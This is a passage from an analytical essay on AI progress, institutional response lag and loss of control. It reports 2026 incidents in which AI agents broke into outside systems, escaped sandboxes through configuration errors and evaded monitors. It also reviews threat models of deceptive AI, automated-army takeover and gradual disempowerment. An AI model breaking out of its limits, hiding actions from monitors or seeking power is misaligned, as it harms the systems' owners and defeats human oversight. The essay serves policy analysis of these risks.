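| OpenAI finds its agents responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Early public scrutiny | Subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, late August | Parliamentary hearing, 6 October |

These incidents are an unusual sample because outsiders know their dates. Others may have taken longer to find or may still be undetected. OpenAI began its wider review of past activity after the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack it might not have found the Medicare breach when it did. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's cases went back to April, according to the Anadolu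 Agency, and the company disclosed them on 30 July.

Australia's response has been quick compared with the laws above. After a break-in by an OpenAI agent, the government ordered a rapid review and has accepted all its recommendations, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. AI companies would have to report such incidents immediately, and a new regulator would evaluate models and could impose penalties. But the government plans to introduce the bill only in 2027, and until it passes, companies decide whether to disclose a break-in.

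### What the companies stopped

Once OpenAI understood what had happened in July, it immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed its projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks had ended. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

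The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and tests continued. Still, the pause delayed OpenAI's main product while the company was racing its rivals, and OpenAI wrote that the new security work had come at great cost.

A separate discovery also delayed Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the safeguards the company had added before release. OpenAI had first treated a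 model as "High", the level below, only in February, so its models moved up a level in about seven months, slightly less time than the EU took to postpone part of its law.

OpenAI's repairs in August did not prevent a second pause. It began on 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily take while hiding from its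 monitors. It fixed the problems it had found and resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter and broader than the first, and the company tested its defences more thoroughly before restarting, so it had learned something in between. But in August it had restarted its largest training run with weaknesses that its own agents could find within days once they were told to look. Outsiders had no chance to object to the October restart, because OpenAI didn't announce it until the 23rd, three weeks after training had resumed.

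In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These decisions delayed work at both companies and probably cost them money, and no government is known to have ordered any of them.

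### The White House accord

The main federal response in the United States was also voluntary. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, partly to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee oversees the results.

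The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the January deadline, the standards will be in place about six months after OpenAI's admission, a faster response than any law in the table above. The time horizon would have grown nearly threefold in those six months.

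A company that misses the accord's deadlines faces no penalty, and no agency supervises compliance. The accord does not specify what the auditors must test or who they should be. Each company hires its own auditors, which recalls the Act of 1802, whose visitors knew the mill owners. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but the agreement of 3 December only added deadlines.

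Authorities with existing legal powers could do more. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the company's admission. The SEC took roughly as long to approve trading pauses after the Flash Crash of 2010, but those pauses were a remedy, while a subpoena only begins an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. It is expected to demand documents and testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is still considering how existing liability laws apply to AI, and its report is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

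### Whether anyone can check

The companies' pauses are evidence against the view that nobody will stop a profitable technology in time. OpenAI interrupted its most important work twice in three months, and its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If this works as planned, detection and decision together would take about an hour, compared with 55 days in each of the two incidents, and no legislature could shorten its own procedures nearly as much.

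There are two reasons for caution. First, the incidents, like the Flash Crash, did damage that people could repair, so a response within weeks was soon enough. Second, most of the information about the new monitoring comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the company's internal systems in a pilot review and reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

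A company can repair its systems in days, but outsiders need access to confirm the repair, and companies currently choose whether to grant it. Auditors under the accord will also depend on voluntary access. Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028. If the time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, it will by then be at least ten times what it was when OpenAI resumed training in October.

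## Can control be lost before AI has spread through the economy?

Slow diffusion gives people time only if AI must spread before it can do harm. The break-ins of 2026 did not depend on how many banks or hospitals used AI, because agents carried them out during tests, training runs and research inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have made the fullest case for slow diffusion, still think that most serious harm could happen only after AI had spread.

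### Why deployment matters to the argument

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." If that is right, a breakthrough in a laboratory harms nobody until someone puts it to work. Every firm, court and agency that considers using it can refuse, set conditions or see how others fare first. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people need not worry as much about how fast AI develops, even if it learns to improve itself.

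The premise rests on a distinction between capability and power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, so a highly capable system that isn't connected to anything has very little of it. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, and they expect organisations to do much of this anyway by trusting AI with minor tasks first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important.

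However, the argument uses "deployment" in two senses. When Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, they use "deployment" to mean the release of a new capability, which can be almost instant. If risks begin with deployment in this sense, they can begin on the day of release. Slow diffusion protects only against harms that require AI to be widely used or in charge of important work. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, which armed forces could adopt without waiting for the rest of the economy.

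### How much damage one broken link can do

Jones gives a reason to expect harm from AI before its large benefits. Weak links delay the benefits, but damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is someone who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The equation for weak links shows how lopsided this is. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, suppose a group of tasks makes up a share s of output and the amount of work done in it changes by a factor f. Total output then changes by a factor of

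1 / (1 − s + s/f)

With software's share at 2%, an unlimited amount of it would raise American output by only about 2%. But an attack that cut the work software does to a tenth of its current level would lower output by 15%, and a cut to a hundredth would lower it by two-thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the cut to a tenth would roughly halve output.

These figures assume that nobody finds a way around the damage. In practice, people would restore backups and do some of the work by hand, so much of the loss might last only days or weeks. A dangerous virus that escaped from a hacked laboratory would be much harder to contain.

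An attacker does not have to wait for the victim to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones noted that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare, and left his audience to imagine a world in which every person had them. A newsletter writer who attended one of Jones's lectures concluded in Future Economist that the harms could start as soon as AI is first deployed, while the benefits are delayed. Jones wants to prepare in the years before growth accelerates, but those years may not be safe.

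Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can still stop the fraud. To prevent biological weapons, they favour checks on people who order the materials. They also expect AI to help defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attack.

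That is plausible for a company like Google, which has already added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. But a hospital that takes years to adopt AI will probably take years to adopt AI defences too. Slow diffusion would then increase the danger, because it would delay defenders more than attackers.

### The heaviest users are the companies that build AI

Jones's slides also describe a second danger, in which people have to keep control of entities more powerful than themselves. Misuse, by contrast, leaves people in control, even if they are the wrong people. People could lose control early only if AI were doing important work somewhere before it spread to the rest of the economy, most likely in AI research.

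Pouladian, in *The bottleneck migrates*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and adds that the share was tiny two years earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, and the Mythos preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

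Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The rise could have been from 0.1% to 10%, or from only 0.01% to 1%. In September it announced an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Willison (2026) thought a chart of coding agents' growing role in daily work was the best illustration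 of how much OpenAI had changed that year.

Outsiders have not confirmed any of these figures, and both companies sell the coding agents they describe. Still, the figures contrast sharply with the wider American economy, where only about 5% of working hours involved generative AI in August 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI systems making up most of it.

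Such growth would make oversight harder even if no agent tried to escape. If engineers merge eight times as much code and spend the same time checking it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. They can have AI do some of the checking, but then they depend on AI to find AI's mistakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the risk of losing control might grow if AI systems could fully build their own successors.

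### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI could become far more capable while remaining a minor part of the economy if it sped up AI research enough. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a model of what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress with no growth in human labour or computing power.

Their model is based on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers improve the algorithms again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against the loop.

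Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 100 and research adds 20 a year, which is growth of 20%. Once efficiency reaches 200, research must add 40 a year to keep growth at 20%. If it adds 30, growth slows to 15%, and if it adds 50, growth rises to 25%. Growth therefore speeds up only if yearly improvements rise by a larger percentage than efficiency itself.

Cunningham and colleagues write this condition with elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The condition is

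e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

where e₁ is the direct effect of existing efficiency on yearly improvements, e₂ is the effect of AI's capabilities on those improvements, and e₃ is the effect of efficiency on capabilities. In industries from farming to semiconductors, e₁ alone is well below one, so the core loop, e₂ × e₃, would have to make up the difference. Full automation of research would not guarantee this. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but in this model the process can still fade if improvements become too hard to find.

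They quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%, because both had been roughly tripling each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

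The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. To average 15%, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

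Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean only 2–4% a point. Research also speeds up less than engineering does, because experiments still need computing power.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

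The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the same formula, 2.5-fold progress would raise the threshold to about 18%, and tenfold progress would lower it to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. The threshold would also be higher if research effort has recently grown faster than assumed, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but its result is too uncertain and too close to the threshold to offer much reassurance.

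An acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some new algorithms may also work well only with more computing power, and local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI helps to improve itself, but that this won't lead to a very fast takeoff.

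Forecasts vary accordingly. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. He was predicting a different event, since a system could build its successor without speeding up AI progress.

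### Faster research without faster growth

The core feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve AI software. The condition for acceleration doesn't include the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, so AI research could speed up while economic growth barely changed.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. It is harder to check automatically whether a manager has treated an employee wisely.

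Narrow progress can still be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress in software, among other areas, and Jones expects misuse there too. An agent that learns to find flaws in its own training code may also become better at finding flaws in a bank's code. Narrow progress could also become broad. For example, AI research agents might discover algorithms that learn new tasks from far fewer examples, which would help with work the agents had been bad at.

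### Replies to the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two employees to approve every large payment, a better algorithm doesn't remove that requirement. They would also give each system access only to what it needs, monitor it and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They think such control requires neither giving AI safe goals nor a scientific breakthrough. They also think it would be much more manageable if AI does not become superhuman at persuasion, since a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people into giving it access.

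This argument is good for limits that people enforce or that depend on physical equipment. It is weaker for software limits, such as the closed environments that OpenAI's agents broke out of in September, because AI is quickly getting better at finding software flaws.

Another reply is that real power requires access to factories, laboratories, money and institutions, which an AI system would have to earn. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise distinguishes faster progress in models from its effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities may do less to remove the barriers between the two than people often assume. For example, an AI system that designed a deadly virus would still need someone to make it.

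Extending trust gradually works well against a system that makes obvious mistakes, but less well against one that behaves properly until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. They may be right, but safety then depends on that engineering succeeding, and slow diffusion contributes little.

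Research agents can already change the code that trains the next models, and they run on some of the world's largest computer systems. This gives them influence over future AI, though not control of an army or an economy. To gain that control, an agent would need money, human helpers or control of equipment, and each step would give people another chance to stop it. Losing control of AI inside a company would therefore be dangerous but not yet catastrophic.

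The most practical reply is that internal use is a form of deployment, so governments can regulate it. A company that lets AI write its training code has deployed that AI, even if no one outside can buy it. A law could require human approval for certain changes, or outside inspection before a company lets agents run experiments on their own. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if AI could do all AI research, regulation could keep people involved. According to Interconnects, only two or perhaps three companies have access to the best models, so there would be few companies to inspect.

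This reply is persuasive, but it relies on regulation instead of slow diffusion to protect people. Slow diffusion does so without anyone having to act, while regulation works only if a government passes it, enforces it and knows what is happening inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They suggest that the companies publish this, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Without such figures, outsiders might learn of an acceleration only when a much more capable model comes out.

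### Which harms slow diffusion delays

The protection that slow diffusion offers depends on where AI has to be in use before the harm can happen.

| Harm | Where AI has to be in use | Does slow diffusion delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Many firms across the economy | Yes |
| Courts, banks or power companies that cannot work without AI nobody understands | Those institutions | Yes |
| Accidents with medical AI or self-driving vehicles | Hospitals and roads | Yes |
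| Cyberattacks and biological attacks by people who misuse AI | The attacker's computer | No, and slow defenders may be more exposed |
| Loss of control over AI that does AI research | A few AI companies | No |
| One company or government gaining far more powerful AI than any other | That company or government | No |
| Misuse or failure of military AI | Armed forces | Only if armed forces adopt AI slowly |

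People could thus lose control either before or after AI has spread through the economy. They could lose control of an AI system inside the company that built it much earlier than they could lose control of institutions that depend on AI, because those institutions would have to adopt it first.

Slow diffusion might still limit the damage in that case. An escaped system would have fewer robots to command and fewer power stations or payment systems already run by AI, so it would have to rely more on hacking and persuading people. That would make a takeover harder, but would do little to protect computer systems already connected to the internet.

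## Would falling behind be permanent?

Long hours in the mills ruined some British children's health for life, but Parliament never lost the power to shorten those hours, and wages eventually recovered. Institutions that lag fail to prevent harm, and some of that harm is permanent for the people it affects. The argument for catastrophe depends on a worse outcome, in which people lose the ability to correct mistakes at all.

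*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of every realistic way to regain it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. Handing work to machines doesn't by itself amount to this, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts that falling behind would be permanent has to explain how people would lose all three.

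### A test for reversibility

Let L be the response lag, and let W be the time from a problem's appearance until nobody can reverse it any longer. Correction works if

L < W

Now suppose AI makes events move k times as fast, so that W shrinks to W/k while L stays the same. Correction then works only if

k < W / L

If the lag is six years, as in the earlier hypothetical, and the damage would become irreversible after thirty years at the usual pace, institutions could cope with any speed-up below fivefold. With a tenfold speed-up, the damage would become irreversible after three years, three years before the remedy arrived, so a mistake that could have been corrected at the usual pace would become permanent.

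In other cases L never ends, because nobody recognises the problem or because the people who do can't get anyone to act. Correction then fails however slow the change is, so slowing it only postpones the loss.

Both quantities are hard to estimate in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to control them. They warn that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had spare capacity, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

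### When states and firms no longer need people

Governments can't easily ignore their citizens, whose work produces much of the tax revenue and who staff the army, the police and the civil service. Firms need people as workers and customers. *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and markets serve human interests partly because of this dependence. That dependence would fade as machines became more competitive than people at labour, decisions, art and even companionship, and this could happen without any AI system seeking power or conspiring with others.

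The effects could reinforce each other. If a few AI companies replaced workers as the main source of tax revenue, a finance minister would have more reason to please those companies than to keep voters healthy and educated. The companies could then use their influence to win laws that made automation cheaper, further reducing the need for workers. Cultural movements whose ideas impoverished or killed their members have tended to lose out to others, but they could flourish if machines did the work. People's loss of influence could become permanent because they would have too little left to reverse it.

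The same process could take eighty years and end in the same place. Speed mainly determines how many chances people get to intervene while they still have leverage. With elections every five years, voters would have one or two chances during a transition of five to ten years, and about sixteen over eighty years. But a slow loss may be harder to notice, because each step is small and the people who remember the earlier arrangement die.

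### When the measurements look good

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and making someone feel certain is easier than helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well on measurable goals because every attempt gets a score, so Christiano expects AI to become much better at achieving them than at achieving goals that are hard to measure.

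Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 500 of them. An AI system told to cut reported crime makes the reporting form longer and the replies more discouraging. Reports fall to 100, an 80% improvement in the official figures, while actual crimes rise to 1,100.

A survey of victims would reveal the problem, and the city could then choose a better target. Christiano expects this kind of repair to work for a while. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to design the repairs, and that AI would be pursuing some measurable target too. Eventually the combined effect of these systems would be to resist any large repair. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, in which case the detection part of the response lag would never end.

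He also describes a more sudden failure. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well helps a system that seeks influence. Such systems would behave usefully for as long as people could remove them. But society could come to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and the systems would have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. People might have been good at catching small failures without ever seeing one serious enough to make them reduce their dependence.

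Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He is more definite that once people had delegated enough, nobody would eventually be able to undo the arrangement. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he compared such delegation to having 100 billion employees who do all the work. He argued that the system could stop anyone who tried to undo it, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI, would oppose the attempt.

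He thinks faster progress makes these problems worse, but he would be frightened even if they took several years to develop. If progress is very fast, he expects much the same failure to happen inside an AI company instead of across the world.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small, real example of AI pursuing a measurable target, a test result, in a way nobody wanted. Hugging Face could notice the intrusion before OpenAI did because it had its own staff and monitoring. That check would be weaker if both companies relied on the same AI for security.

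### A short lead that lasts

Speed does the most direct damage when one country or company gets ahead. The table shows how much larger a leader's economy would be than that of a follower a few years behind on the same path.

| Growth per year | One year behind | Three years behind | Five years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
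| 100% | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |

The technological gap could matter even more. If a century of progress took ten years, a three-year lead would equal thirty years of progress at the old pace, roughly the difference between the armies of 1915 and 1945. At ordinary speeds, rivals have time to copy the leader, and courts and voters have time to restrain it. A very fast transformation might leave too little time for either.

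In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a leader could turn such an advantage into lasting power. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and bureaucracy designed to be totally loyal would remove that risk. Someone not yet in power could seize such an army through a cyberattack, or through secret instructions that an insider planted in its software.

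It is harder for a regime to last for generations, because supporters change their minds and successors have their own ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could remove these obstacles too. A regime could make exact copies of AI systems that held its values, and use surveillance and reliable lie detection to find dissenters. Two governments could even set up machines that would keep enforcing a treaty after both had come to regret it.

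Russia has been cited as evidence that a temporary advantage can have very long effects. Partly thanks to better military technology, it expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it remains powerful today because of that land. But Russia lost large territories in 1917 and 1991, so its gains were partly reversible. Seizing power quickly would not guarantee keeping it forever, and most technologies that might make it permanent do not exist yet.

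### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes by a critic of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even if machines did all the work, people would still own them unless they gave that ownership up. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, companies could create new AI workers so easily that competition might push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. A reader commenting on *Gradual disempowerment* added that shareholders already profit from companies they do not run.

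The critic thinks the likelier outcome is that a few owners, executives and officials hold nearly all the power, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. If developers can make AI do what they intend, the critic finds it hard to see why those few would let themselves lose control, since they could ask a truthful AI system where their decisions were leading. The critic considers the disempowerment of all humans in that case about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This answers the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but billions of people could still be left with almost no power.

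History also gives owners of capital some reason to worry. When the Industrial Revolution began, the landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet it lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, according to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). Factories and railways earned far more than land, and much of the growth went to new firms in which the old owners held no stake. Today's owners might miss out on growth from AI in the same way, because they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

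Readers of the essay objected that many heirs of the nobility are still rich, but a class can keep its wealth after losing its power. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the aristocrats lost power to other people. Machines such as steam engines were never legally allowed to own property, and governments could likewise refuse to let AI systems own anything.

If they did allow it, ownership would probably shift over decades. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 20%. They would own half of all wealth after about 57 years, which leaves time to change the law. If the rates were 3% and 2%, it would take about 470 years.

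But ownership is worth something only if courts and police enforce it. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order to their largely automated forces, which don't carry it out. If that happened, people could lose everything they owned in a day, whatever their legal rights. Control over force therefore matters more than ownership, and societies have more reason to be careful about automating soldiers and police than about automating accountants.

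### Rivals and resistance

Competition might keep correction possible. If one automated company cheated, competitors who lost money as a result would have a reason to expose it, and governments with AI of their own could help stop it. Differences between countries might also help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to keep developing and adopting AI at different speeds and under different rules. If so, people in one country could learn from another's mistakes.

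However, the same competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the advantage could go to whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety. The critic of Kulveit and colleagues replies that only a few countries and companies would have to agree to hold back. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each would have reason to keep its promises, and AI could help them negotiate. This works as long as a cheater expects to be punished later. If a single breach could bring a decisive lead, the others might never be able to punish it, so such agreements become harder to sustain as growth gets faster.

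Jedlička's main complaint is that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and people don't fight back. He points to strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI, and notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. People may also react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology.

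This is a good reason to doubt that people would passively let their influence disappear, but much depends on when they resist. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. According to Jedlička, they also assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. He himself says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Resistance would thus have its best chance while AI still depended on human workers, but the danger would also be least obvious then.

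### Going back

People have often undone part of their dependence on a technology. Jedlička agrees that societies have so far often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns of survivorship bias, since only societies that survived their mistakes are still here to study their own history. He also mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies depended on them.

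How easily an institution could go back to human staff depends partly on whether anyone still knows how to do the work. If a career lasts forty years, about seven-eighths of an office's former staff would still be of working age five years after AI replaced them, but hardly any would be after forty years. In this respect a fast change is easier to reverse than a slow one. But if the economy grew by 30% a year, output would almost quadruple in those five years, and the old staff could produce far less than the machines. A government that wanted to go back would have to ask the public to accept a huge fall in income.

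The critic of Kulveit and colleagues thinks there is little need to work on gradual disempowerment now, because it would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened and, with AI's help, respond far better than they could today. But the critic also describes how this could fail. People who profit from AI might adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, buy AI systems that play down the danger, and treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. Those who held back would own less and less of the economy.

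Waiting is reasonable only if somebody can tell when the ability to go back is disappearing. Some signs are easy to check. A finance ministry can publish how much of its revenue still comes from taxes on wages, and a court or power company can test how much it depends on AI by trying to run without it for a week.

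## Can institutions be sped up, or the change slowed down?

If institutions would otherwise respond too late, people could make them respond faster, prepare before a problem appears, or slow AI down. AI itself might make institutions faster. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower AI development.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Detection should be the easiest part of the lag to shorten. AI can read every accident report, complaint and server log as it arrives, which no agency has the staff to do. OpenAI hopes its new monitoring system will cut detection time from weeks to minutes.

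AI can also speed up much of the work behind a decision, such as summarising evidence, drafting clauses and predicting what a rule would cost. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI diplomats that negotiate with full knowledge of both sides' secrets, announce the agreed deal and forget the rest.

Other parts of a decision are slow on purpose. A company accused of breaking a rule needs time to prepare its defence, voters need time to hear both sides, and the losers have to accept the result. An AI system might write a fair judgment in a minute, but people would have little reason to trust the system until many of its judgments had held up. AI also helps people delay decisions. A lobbyist can use it to send a regulator ten thousand different objections, each of which may need an answer.

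Implementation, too, can only partly be sped up. AI can write software and guidance quickly, but a new inspectorate still has to hire inspectors and find out which of its rules people evade.

Making institutions even somewhat faster could help a lot. Suppose AI cut the six-year lag in the earlier hypothetical to 26 months, with two months to detect the problem, eighteen to legislate and six to fix it. If the damage would become irreversible after thirty years at the usual pace of change, institutions could then cope with change almost fourteen times faster than usual, compared with five times before. That would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. But if the damage would become irreversible after only ten years at the usual pace, a tenfold speed-up would leave institutions twelve months, less than half the time they would need.

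A legislature can also decide before the problem appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of very fast progress, for example when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. If a law took effect automatically at that point, no time would be lost deciding what to do. But companies produce the measurements themselves, as Anthropic did for Claude's share of its research, and a company that wanted to stay below a legal trigger could choose definitions that kept it there.

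### How much governments use AI

Governments can't gain any of this time unless officials use AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the American federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. She argued that if the gap kept growing, the government would be unable to respond to the most serious problems AI might cause, and democratic institutions could lose legitimacy.

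More recent evidence is somewhat better. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), federal agencies have adopted AI faster and for more purposes in recent years, but a handful of large agencies account for most of the use. Gallup found that federal and state workers rapidly took up AI over two years, though the public sector still lagged behind the leading private industries. In many countries, government AI projects rarely get beyond a trial. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a British parliamentary committee, which found few examples of successful large-scale adoption and no systematic way of sharing lessons from the trials.

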